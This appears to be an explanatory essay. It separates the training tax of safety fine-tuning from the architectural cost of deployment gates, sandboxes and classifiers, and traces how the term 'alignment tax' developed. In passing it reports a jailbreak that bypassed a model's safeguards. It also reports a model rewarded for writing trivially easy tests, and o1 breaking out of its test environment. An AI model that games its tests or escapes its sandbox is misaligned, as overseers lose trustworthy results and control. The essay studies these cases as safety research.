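# Architectural safety cost and the alignment tax of safety training

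## Two ways safety can lower an AI system's performance

Some measures that developers take to keep AI systems from causing harm also make those systems less useful. Safety training can do this by changing the model itself, so the loss is present wherever the model is used. Deployment restrictions leave the model unchanged but limit what it may do, for instance by requiring it to ask before acting or by letting it touch only certain files. Writers on AI safety have used the term "alignment tax" for both losses. The two differ in who bears them and in what it takes to reverse them, and the size of one can't be inferred from a measurement of the other.

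### A coding assistant, trained and then restricted

Suppose a coding assistant is built on a large language model. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what text it produces from the text it receives. They change during training but not during ordinary use.

If the developer wants the assistant to refuse requests for malware and avoid destructive commands, the usual method is further training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe a typical sequence. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then moves it towards outputs that people, or a reward model that predicts people's ratings, rate higher. Two forms of preference tuning are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers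 without a separate reward model. Either can make the assistant safer but also somewhat worse at tasks the developer didn't mean to affect, because the updates that teach refusal may disturb weights that support, say, reasoning about code. Sun and colleagues regard this interference as one mechanism among several. Badly calibrated refusals and poorly chosen training data can do similar damage.

The developer may also change what the training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes the immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the discounted sum of expected future rewards. A myopic objective drops that sum. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with an overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness, so the agent maximizes immediate reward plus approval. This is meant to keep the agent from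 learning multi-step schemes that earn high reward but that no human understands. *MONA* also notes that the agent may miss very good strategies that humans can't understand. Only the training is myopic. The trained assistant can still work through a fifty-step task, so any loss of performance comes from the change in its weights, not from a limit on how long it may run.

The deployment architecture is everything outside the model's weights that determines what the model may see and do: the tools, permissions, approvals and budget, and the loop that connects them. It is separate from the architecture of the neural network. In an agent loop, the model acts, reads the result and chooses its next action without a person in between. Documentation from Anthropic, which makes the coding assistant Claude Code, gives an example in which the model is told to fix the failing tests in a file. On the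 first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it reports that it has finished. If a developer caps the run at two turns, it stops before the edit, and the bug stays unfixed even though the model could have fixed it.

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. A person, a fixed rule or another model can do the checking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops to ask the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The four-turn repair would then need perhaps three approvals, one for each test run and one for the edit.

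Scope is the set of tools and data a system may use and the tasks it may perform. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, describes separate settings for scope and gates. A sandbox limits where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask for approval. Both kinds of restriction are common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 had run-time approval and 16 had configurable scope.

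### Defining the two costs

Write V(weights, architecture) for the performance of the whole system, where V might be the share of a fixed set of programming tasks that the assistant completes correctly. The training tax is the drop in V when safety training changes the weights and the deployment architecture stays fixed. The architectural cost is the drop in V when somebody restricts the deployment architecture and the weights stay fixed:

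- training tax = V(base, A) − V(safety-trained, A), for any one architecture A
- architectural cost = V(W, free) − V(W, restricted), for any one set of weights W

Either difference can come out below zero. The safety measure has then raised performance, and the result is a negative tax.

Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax in the first way, as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. The closest precedent for a V with two arguments is *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which expresses a benchmark score as B(M, H) for a model M and a harness H. The harness is the software that builds the model's context, handles its tool calls, checks its outputs and decides when to stop. The paper is about comparing models fairly and barely discusses safety, but its figures leave little doubt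 that the harness affects the score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standardized harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. The paper also cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%, so narrowing an agent's scope does not always lower its performance.

Comparisons of numbers based on these definitions should account for the baseline. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from a model fresh out of pre-training, but their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. A tax measured from that later point leaves out any performance lost or gained in the earlier training.

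The other is V itself. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, and the quality of its tests counted towards its reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so easy that passing them meant little. The model trained with the myopic objective earned less training reward but did much better on high-quality held-out tests. The change in training therefore has a tax if V is the training reward, but a negative tax if V is performance on the held-out tests.

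### The two-by-two table

Let the assistant attempt 100 tasks, and let V be the number it completes. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Free deployment | Restricted deployment | Architectural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 80 | 62 | 18 |
| Safety-trained weights | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| Training tax | 6 | 2 | |

The training tax is 6 if the assistant runs freely and 2 if it has to ask before running commands. The architectural cost is 18 with the base weights and 14 with the safety-trained ones. Both measures together take the assistant from 80 to 60, a drop of 20. Measuring each cost separately from the top left cell gives 6 and 18, which add up to 24.

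The missing 4 is the interaction, the amount by which one measure's cost changes when the other safety measure is also in place. It is the same for both measures, since 6 − 2 and 18 − 14 both equal 4. Overlapping failures are one possible explanation. If neither measure ever makes the assistant succeed at a task the base model would have failed, then safety training causes 6 failures, the approval requirement causes 18, and 4 tasks are in both groups. One of those 4 might be a task that requires wiping a database, which the safety-trained model declines and a cautious user would have refused to permit anyway. Adding the two separate costs counts each shared task twice, but the assistant can fail it only once.

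The two costs can also interact so that the total is more than their sum. According to Anthropic, when a gate blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If safety training made the model quicker to give up after a rejection, the gate would lower the trained model's performance more than the base model's. If the bottom right cell were 50 instead of 60, the total cost would be 30, which is 6 more than the two separate costs combined.

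There is therefore no single correct way to divide the 20 points between training and restrictions. A company that trains first loses 6 points to training and then 14 to the restrictions. If it restricts the system first, it loses 18 points to the restrictions and then 2 to training. An outside researcher with access only to the safety-trained weights can fill in only the second row, which gives an architectural cost of 14 points but no information about the training tax.

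*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) draws a similar line between what a model is inclined to do and what it is allowed to do, and calls the two concerns orthogonal. They may be orthogonal as engineering problems, but there is good reason to expect that the performance costs of safety measures in the weights and in the architecture will not simply add up. On *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of 98 scientific tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 46.97 with Claude Code as its harness and 32.85 with Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.12 with Claude Code and 37.59 with Codex. Switching from Codex to Claude Code therefore raised one model's score by 14 points and lowered the other's by 15. These figures do not measure the interaction defined above, because they compare two different models rather than one model before and after safety training, and the benchmark's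 designers ran few repetitions of each task. They are still a reason not to assume that the interaction is zero.

How far the warning applies seems to depend on the tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports how closely rankings of the same models agree across different scaffolds (also called harnesses). Agreement ranged from 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The paper recommends using several scaffolds to evaluate the underlying model, but accepts a single one when the study is about the deployed combination of model and scaffold. By the same reasoning, a training tax measured under one architecture is weak evidence of the tax under another.

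### Who pays, and who can undo it

The training tax affects everyone who uses the weights. If safety training made the assistant worse at a kind of debugging, even users whose work never posed any risk get the worse debugging. A developer could maintain a second set of weights for those users, but that means another round of training and another model to test and serve. According to *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), the main disadvantage of alignment at training time is that each change in operational priorities requires retraining, which takes time and computing power. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) adds that such training may not keep pace with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

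A developer can lift a restriction for one deployment and keep it for others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two deployments of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. The partners therefore avoided much of the architectural cost that remained for public users. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new external classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs) within about two weeks. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging.

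Lost performance can be recovered just as quickly. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology queries were blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten and retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. According to the announcement, Anthropic started with such broad blocking because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

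The person a restriction hinders often cannot remove it, however. A Claude Code user can change the permission mode mid-session with a keystroke, but an employer's administrators can disable the modes with fewer prompts through settings that users cannot override. Users of Fable 5 cannot turn off its classifiers.

When a safeguard is easy to remove, users may remove too much of it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python". Such a broad rule recovers most of the lost performance but gives up much of the protection.

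### Borderline cases

Some safety measures are easy to assign to the wrong category. A rough test is to imagine deploying the same weights without prompts, filters or gates, and to count whatever performance loss remains as training tax.

A refusal learned in training is in the model's weights, so the performance lost to it is a training tax, even though it can look identical to the user to a program blocking the request. Trębacz and colleagues make this point in a footnote about Codex's Full Access mode, where the local environment enforces no rules but the model is still one that OpenAI trained to obey policy.

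System prompts are harder to classify. They are standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's request, and because they don't change the weights, any performance loss they cause is an architectural cost. But they are a weak restriction. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Wang and colleagues compare relying on safety policies written in natural language to asking the agent to promise to behave. How much a prompt restrains the model, and how much it lowers performance, depends on how the weights respond to instructions, so one would expect large interactions between the prompt and the weights.

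A filter or classifier outside the model belongs to the architecture, even though the classifier is a trained model with its own weights. The weights in V are those of the model that the classifier protects. Fable 5's fallback also belongs to the architecture, because the routing that sends a blocked query to a different model is part of the deployment. Anthropic reported that an earlier generation of its classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. For the next generation, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a fortyfold reduction in computing compared with the paper's own baseline classifier.

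Extra refusals lower the number of tasks completed, but extra computing does not. The same count also misses human time, which is a bigger problem. In a snapshot of internal use that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions fell outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At an assumed half-minute each, approving them would take six hours. If the user approves everything, the assistant completes the same tasks it would have completed without the gate, so the architectural cost measured in completed tasks is zero. The six hours count as architectural cost only if V measures performance within a budget, such as the tasks completed per working day or with at most a given number of approvals. The hours that people spend rating answers for preference tuning do not count as training tax on any such measure, because they go into building the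 model and do not reduce what it can do afterwards.

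## Why "alignment tax" came to mean both costs

People who write about AI risk first used "alignment tax" for any extra cost of making an AI system safe. Machine learning researchers then applied it to a measurable cost, the drop in a model's test scores after fine-tuning. Both senses remain in use, so a figure for "the alignment tax" may describe the training tax alone or include architectural cost. Writers often don't specify which.

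### From extra time to any extra cost

The idea is older than the name. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes longer because it involves extra code, extra testing and giving up some of the fastest methods. He let readers vote on a proposition comparing two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every possible corner, while the other, a responsible project, hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The proposition is that the responsible project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

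Most of the delays Yudkowsky listed arise during development, when people write additional modules, test for longer, and avoid large neural networks where they need to understand exactly what a component does. But he also noted that in some designs every major event has to go through a human, which limits how fast the whole process can run. This requirement would continue to cause delays after the system was finished. His list of development costs therefore included an architectural cost before anyone called these costs a tax.

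Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that he attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. The tax is the gap between them, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano said that developers and governments can pay the tax, for instance by agreeing with one another to bear it. He said researchers can also reduce it, either by improving algorithms that are easy to align or by finding ways to align algorithms that already work well.

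AI safety researchers' wikis kept the term broad. They count developer time, extra computing and lost performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative. One such entry, quoted in the blog post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, describes a scale from no tax, where aligning the system loses no performance, to the maximum tax, where it loses all performance and alignment is functionally impossible. The definition covers every kind of cost, but the scale measures only lost performance. Wiktionary's definition is narrower and treats the tax as a cost to an AI's capabilities.

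### The narrowing to fine-tuning losses

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made some of the first measurements of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They described a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than "raw or unaligned models", and tested it on two safety measures. One was a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The other was context distillation, in which they trained a model without the prompt to match the probabilities that the original model assigned to text with the prompt.

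Any loss from the prompt is an architectural cost, and any loss from distillation, which changes the weights, is a training tax. Askell and colleagues called both an "alignment tax" and plotted them in one chart for a word-prediction test, where both were small. It made sense to compare them because both methods were attempts to produce the same behavior. They also pointed out that the prompt takes up room in the model's limited context and uses computing power every time the model runs, neither of which a test score measures.

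The term's meaning narrowed further in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In this paper, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback. After fine-tuning, scores fell on some public tests of question answering, common-sense reasoning and translation, and the paper called this "an example of an 'alignment tax'".

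Ouyang and colleagues gave fine-tuning losses as an example of an alignment tax, but did not claim they were the only kind. Anyone with two sets of weights and a benchmark can calculate such a tax, without a deployed product or people to approve its actions. That probably helped the narrow sense spread, and by 2026 Sun and colleagues were using it as their whole definition of the term.

### Taxonomies that keep the two costs together

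Several writers have divided the broad term into parts. None of them drew the line between weights and deployment architecture.

Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project, distinguished performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax exists when the more aligned model performs worse on some capability than the pretrained model. Development taxes are the money and effort spent on alignment, such as researchers' time and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought that by the time of writing OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three.

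Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at inference (when it is answering, not training) to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. For example, if the model recovers its lost performance by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer ("best-of-2"), the tax is 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. By the same counting it should be 30%, because the first of the four answers is not extra.

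This measure is appealing because it converts a benchmark loss into money, but it suits the training tax much better than the architectural cost. If a sandbox keeps a coding assistant off the network and the task requires downloading a package, even a thousand attempts may fail, and no percentage describes the loss. If a gate makes the assistant wait for approval, the scarce resource is the reviewer's time, which extra inference doesn't supply.

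Leike nevertheless put restrictions on products under the same heading. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety mitigations that made some legitimate uses harder. Leike classed this as a performance tax, because the model effectively did worse on those uses than it could have without the mitigations. He did not distinguish mitigations in the model's weights from filters around it. Two competitors with fewer mitigations, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, though he warned that this was only a correlation and that the products differed in other ways. Elsewhere in the post he came close to separating the costs. He noted that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, which suggests a negative tax. But he added that the preference figures did not account for content restrictions, which might impose a further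 tax.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) introduced a distinction between training competitiveness, which is whether the process of producing an AI is competitive, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished product is. Training competitiveness concerns what the training requires, not what it does to the model, so it is not the counterpart of the training tax, despite the similar name. If safety training is cheap and quick but leaves the model worse at debugging, the proposal is competitive in training but not in performance.

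*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness, and argues that their relative importance depends on how AI develops. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage, date matters most, and a project whose AI is twice as capable at half the price will lose if it finishes 100 days late. If AI agents gradually take over the economy across decades, a 100-day delay is mostly irrelevant, and performance and cost matter most.

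Each of these schemes puts an assistant made worse by safety training and an assistant blocked by a gate in the same category, performance. Kokotajlo's comes closest to an exception because he counted the cost of operating a system under cost-competitiveness. The wages of people who approve an agent's actions would go there, but tasks the agent fails because someone refused approval would still fall under performance.

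### The confusion in recent work

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measures a training tax, though readers might expect from the title a study of what happens when developers make agents less autonomous. Li and Zhao compared base models with models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the web pages or files an agent reads. They ran both through the same kind of agent loop, with up to ten steps per task, and found that the trained models completed fewer tasks. The title does fit in one respect, because the damage is greatest when the model works autonomously and may retry after a refusal or an invalid action until it runs out of steps.

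The opposite mix-up appears in a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which argues that RLHF has made leading models more capable as well as safer. The commenter wrote that creating such a model might involve no tax, but that the "runtime cost" is bound to be positive because the model refuses some requests. These refusals happen at run time, but they belong to the training tax because the model learned them through RLHF.

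Another commenter listed three things that people call the alignment tax. Two concern how much harder it is to build a friendly transformative AI than a dangerous one, and the third is the average amount by which alignment work reduces an AI's usefulness. The commenter objected that the third can be negative while the other two are positive, so alignment techniques that make an AI more useful don't show that safe AI is easier to build.

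### Why people treat the costs as one

The term came to cover both costs partly because of the baseline. Since 2017, safe systems have usually been compared with an imagined rival that takes no precautions, so anything the safe system lacks counts as tax. That comparison uses only the top left and bottom right cells of the earlier two-by-two table and leaves out the two that would show where the loss comes from. A developer who has both sets of weights can choose a different baseline.

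Products also tend to combine safety-trained weights with a restricted deployment. Users of a commercial assistant can't measure the training tax because they don't have the base weights. The developer can vary the training or the restrictions separately, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different safeguards.

A completion rate also doesn't show why a task failed, since a refusal, a malformed command and a blocked tool call all count as zero. This seems to be the weakest of the reasons, because researchers can usually look at more than the score. Li and Zhao recorded whether each model's first action was valid, refused or malformed. No tool had returned anything yet, so a failure at that point can't be a reaction to a tool's output. A log of blocked calls would similarly identify many of the failures that a gate causes. Failures are harder to attribute when a rejection leads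 the model to give up on a task it could have finished by another route, because both the gate and the weights contribute.

Finally, buyers may not care whether performance was lost in training or in deployment. Leike argues that in competitive markets, customers who need a capability will move to a less aligned product that performs better, and that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because switching between model providers is easy. A buyer who has to take the product as it is has no reason to ask where the loss occurred, but a company that can widen an agent's permissions for its own staff does.

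### What a single term is good for

The best argument for a broad term is that an assistant that completes fewer tasks than its rival is at a disadvantage whatever caused the loss. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* describes AI companies as optimizing within the taxes and windfalls they know of, where a windfall is a safety strategy that also brings the company a short-term benefit. To do that, a company would have to add them all up. In the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano also preferred a single metric, "competitive with X% overhead", arguing that developers can usually trade performance against cost. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate varies too much, since a system twice as intelligent might be worth four times the price in one scenario and a hundred times the price in another.

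Christiano's first option, paying the tax, may require knowing only the total. Governments that want companies to bear the tax jointly have to know how large it is. His other option, reducing the tax, requires knowing its source, because better fine-tuning won't shorten a queue of actions waiting for approval, and a more precise permission rule won't restore a skill that safety training damaged.

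Errors arise when someone uses a figure for one cost in an argument about the other. A reader who knew only the title of *The Autonomy Tax* might cite it as evidence that restricting agents has a high cost. But if training a model to resist attacks does as much damage as the paper reports, leaving the weights alone and restricting what the agent may access becomes, if anything, more attractive. Similarly, if DALL·E 2 lost users because of filters around the model, that loss is not evidence against safety training.

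Low figures can be misused in the same way. Askell and colleagues found small taxes for a prompt and its distilled equivalent, but they cautioned that more intensive interventions might still carry a large tax. The popularity of RLHF also doesn't imply that requiring human approval of an agent's actions would carry a small one.

This can matter a great deal for automated alignment research, in which AI systems would do the work of making later systems safe. Leike argued that such research could tolerate a very high performance tax because it does not have to compete in a market. If the research would take computing worth 1% of the cost of developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. This arithmetic applies only when a developer can make up the loss by buying more compute. If a research system needs a person's approval for every major step, ten times the compute would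 produce more proposals for the same reviewers to read, and the work would go no faster than they do, as in Yudkowsky's example from 2017.

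## What theory predicts about each cost

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a geometric account of how much safety training disturbs a model's skills, and predicts that part of the training tax will shrink as models grow. The main argument about the architectural cost concerns what a planner loses when it has fewer options. It suggests that this cost will often rise as models make fewer mistakes.

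### Safety and skill as directions

Each layer of a language model encodes text as a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers work from. Young treats a representation as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each number, and safety training as a push that moves the point. Young uses "alignment tax" to mean the training tax, and the equations do not include the deployment architecture.

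The model uses these quantities:

- *v*, the safety direction, is an arrow of length 1. Moving the point along *v* makes the model safer.
- *c*, a capability direction, is an arrow of length 1 that points the way a particular skill, such as coding, improves fastest.
- δ is the push. Its component along *v* is the safety gain, ΔS, and its component along *c* is the change in the skill, ΔC.
- *B*, the perturbation budget, is the greatest length the push may have.

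RLHF and DPO penalize a model for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. Young's budget approximates that penalty with a simple limit on length.

The effect of a push along *v* on the skill depends on the angle α between *v* and *c*. The push leaves the skill unchanged only if the two are at right angles. The tax rate τ measures their overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is the squared length of the projection of *v* onto the capability direction, so for a single skill τ = cos²α. Because τ measures overlap rather than lost performance, a τ of 0.25 does not mean that the model loses a quarter of its score.

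For any given change in the skill, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young calls this curve the frontier. Setting ΔC to zero gives the most safety the developer can get without changing the skill. The first term vanishes and the second becomes B sin α, which equals B√(1−τ). To reach this maximum, the developer removes the part of the push that lies along *c* and uses the whole budget on what remains. If τ is 0.25, then √0.75 is about 0.87, so the developer can get 87% of the safety gain the budget allows without changing the skill. Because of the square root, a moderate overlap reduces the gain only slightly.

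Protecting more skills reduces the free share of the safety gain. If two skills each have a τ of 0.25 and their directions are at right angles, their joint τ is 0.5 and the free share falls to 71%. With four such skills, the joint τ is 1 and the free share is zero. If skills overlap with one another, their joint τ can be less than the sum of their separate values, so the result for a real model depends on how its skills relate to each other as well as to safety.

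### The part that shrinks and the part that stays

Young's prediction about scale starts from the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles, so even unrelated ones overlap a little. A larger representation has more room, and this incidental overlap shrinks. Other features overlap because of how they are related in the data, and extra room does not separate them. The tax rate therefore splits into two parts:

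τ = τ₀ + R(d).

Here τ₀ is the irreducible part and R(d) is the incidental part. If unrelated features point in random directions, R(d) is about *m′*/*d*, where *m′* is the number of skills that have no real connection with safety. For 100 such skills, R(d) is about 0.1 in a representation with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. If τ₀ is zero, this increase in dimensions raises the free share of the safety gain from 95% to 99.5%. If τ₀ is 0.25, the free share never exceeds 87%, however large the model.

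Young expects arithmetic and translation to overlap with safety only incidentally, but expects part of the overlap to be irreducible for persuasive writing and chemistry. Persuasive and manipulative writers both have to model the reader's beliefs and anticipate objections. Much of what a chemist knows about making useful compounds also applies to making dangerous ones.

The incidental part doesn't shrink with scale if the number of unrelated skills grows in proportion to *d*, because *m′*/*d* then stays constant. Larger models can usually do more things, so it isn't obvious whether the incidental part shrinks for them. Young proposes testing this by measuring τ for the same task across a family of models of increasing size to see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

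### What the square hides

Because τ is the square of cos α, it shows that safety and a skill overlap but not whether the overlap hurts or helps the skill. For example, τ is 0.25 when the angle α is either 60° or 120°. To get the largest safety gain, the developer moves the full distance *B* along *v*, which changes the skill by *B* cos α. The skill falls by half of *B* at 120° and rises by half of *B* at 60°, which is a negative tax.

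The revised version of the paper, dated 3 March 2026, does not fix this. It describes the tradeoff at α = 0 as "linear and unavoidable", and states that when τ is 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. But at α = 0 the frontier formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The one-for-one tradeoff occurs at 180°, where τ is also 1. Young recognizes negative taxes in a separate corollary, so the equations allow for them even though the tax rate can't represent them. Reporting the cosine with its sign would fix the problem, and anyone who can measure τ has already measured the cosine.

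A related problem affects a result that Young calls counterintuitive. Young argues that when improving a skill serves one safety goal but harms another, holding the skill fixed improves the tradeoff between the goals. Suppose the goals are at right angles to each other and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with the skill. Holding the skill fixed raises the best equal gain on both goals from 71% to 82% of the maximum, but it also lowers the maximum from *B* to 0.87*B*, so the actual gain stays at 0.71*B*. The constraint cannot raise the actual gain, because every push it permits was already available without it.

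### How well the assumptions hold

Young lists several earlier experiments that fit the theory. One training method keeps safety updates out of the directions that skills use, and it lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young interprets this as a small τ for most skills and a larger one for those two. Another method confines the update to 8 directions out of 4,096. The theory gives an expected disturbance of about 0.2% for each skill, and the measured losses were within 1%.

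These matches are weak evidence, as Young acknowledges, because the experiments came before the theory and any model that ranges from full conflict to independence would fit their results. It is circular to infer a large τ from a large loss and then use τ to explain that loss. A real test would be to measure the angles before safety training and use them to predict which skills will get worse.

The theory also assumes that safety and skills correspond to straight directions. Young's main case has one safety direction, in line with earlier findings that a single direction largely controls refusal. Later work supports this only for some refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after one safety direction was removed, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models almost stopped refusing harmful requests on some test sets, but still refused 30–50% of the requests in categories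 that models should decline for reasons other than safety. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that five directions together could not reliably control refusal in general, though a small set did control refusals that came from safety training.

Safety also involves more than refusal. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), ten directions held 60–70% of the information about the misalignment that fine-tuning had caused. Ten is few compared with the size of a representation, but even those ten leave out about a third of the information. Young's definitions allow safety to occupy several directions. If it does, the tradeoff depends on several angles, and a developer who measured only the refusal direction could miss an overlap in another direction.

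Finally, the theory describes only small changes to the starting model, and its predictions may not hold for larger ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning a model on something harmless, such as mathematics, damages its safety. It argues that even if the first updates are at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't keep later updates that way. If safety training drifts similarly, a skill that seemed unaffected at the start could still suffer by the end. Young accepts that the directions may rotate under large changes, but notes that methods based on linear assumptions have worked better than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

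I trust the theory's qualitative claim, that some skills are more entangled with safety than others, much more than any number calculated from it.

### Taking options away from a planner

In theory, architectural cost is never negative for a perfect planner, which always picks the plan with the best expected result. Let *F* be the set of plans open to a system in a free deployment and *R* the smaller set left after a restriction. Every plan in *R* is also in *F*, so the best plan in *R* can't be better than the best plan in *F*.

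A planner that makes mistakes may choose a bad plan because it looks best, so removing that plan can help. Suppose a coding assistant can fix a bug in three ways. Installing a newer version of a library works in 90 out of 100 tasks, patching the existing code works in 70, and rewriting the whole module works in 20. If an administrator permits only small edits to existing files, patching is the only option left.

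With the restriction, a perfect planner that knows these rates completes 70 tasks instead of 90. A planner that mistakes the rewrite for the best plan on 30% of tasks, and otherwise installs the library, completes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 tasks in the free deployment, so the restriction lets it complete one more.

| Tasks on which the planner wrongly rewrites | Free | Restricted | Architectural cost |
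|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| 10% | 83 | 70 | 13 |
| 0% | 90 | 70 | 20 |

A more precise rule does better. If the administrator blocks only the rewrite, the planner that errs on 30% of tasks goes from 69 to 90, and the perfect planner loses nothing. This may be why the agent mentioned earlier did better with fewer tools, though a shorter list also gives the model less to read. Myopic training instead changes how the model values its options, without changing the options themselves.

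The argument assumes that the restriction changes nothing else, which is often false for gates. A reviewer who rejects a plan may explain what is wrong with it, which can give even a perfect planner facts it lacked. The restriction can also change how other people treat the assistant. A hospital might open its records only to an assistant that cannot send data out, giving that assistant options that an unrestricted one lacks.

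### The dispute over tool-like AI

Writers on AI risk were debating whether people could keep most of the value of advanced AI without letting it act long before coding agents existed. Karnofsky (2012), who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In his account, an agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then takes it. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user the result, along with likely consequences and alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driving to the user.

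Karnofsky thought the architectural cost would be small enough for an AGI in tool mode to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". In tool mode, the AGI does the same calculation as an agent but explains the result instead of acting on it. When others objected that people would build agents to outrace their rivals, he didn't deny that agents might be faster, but answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI design. His remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

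Karnofsky's case depends on whether the system can finish its calculation before anyone acts on it. Google Maps can plan a whole route in advance. The coding assistant in the earlier example can't plan its repair until it has run the tests and seen which ones fail. Run as a tool, it would have to propose each command and wait for a person to carry it out. Karnofsky partly anticipated this problem. He suggested that a tool could have a fixed set of safe ways to collect data, and that developers could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked. Each such change lowers the architectural cost by making the tool more like an agent.

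*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarizes Yudkowsky as replying that tool AI was nontrivial to build and not obviously how AGI should or would develop. More recently, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, objects that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave like agents, whatever their developers want. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This objection concerns how much safety a restriction provides and doesn't show that the restriction has a high cost.

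In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that the architectural safety cost is large and lasting. The essay uses a version of the action-set argument, in which an agent can always match any tool by only communicating, and can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when not to act, so an agent without that data can still make mistakes.

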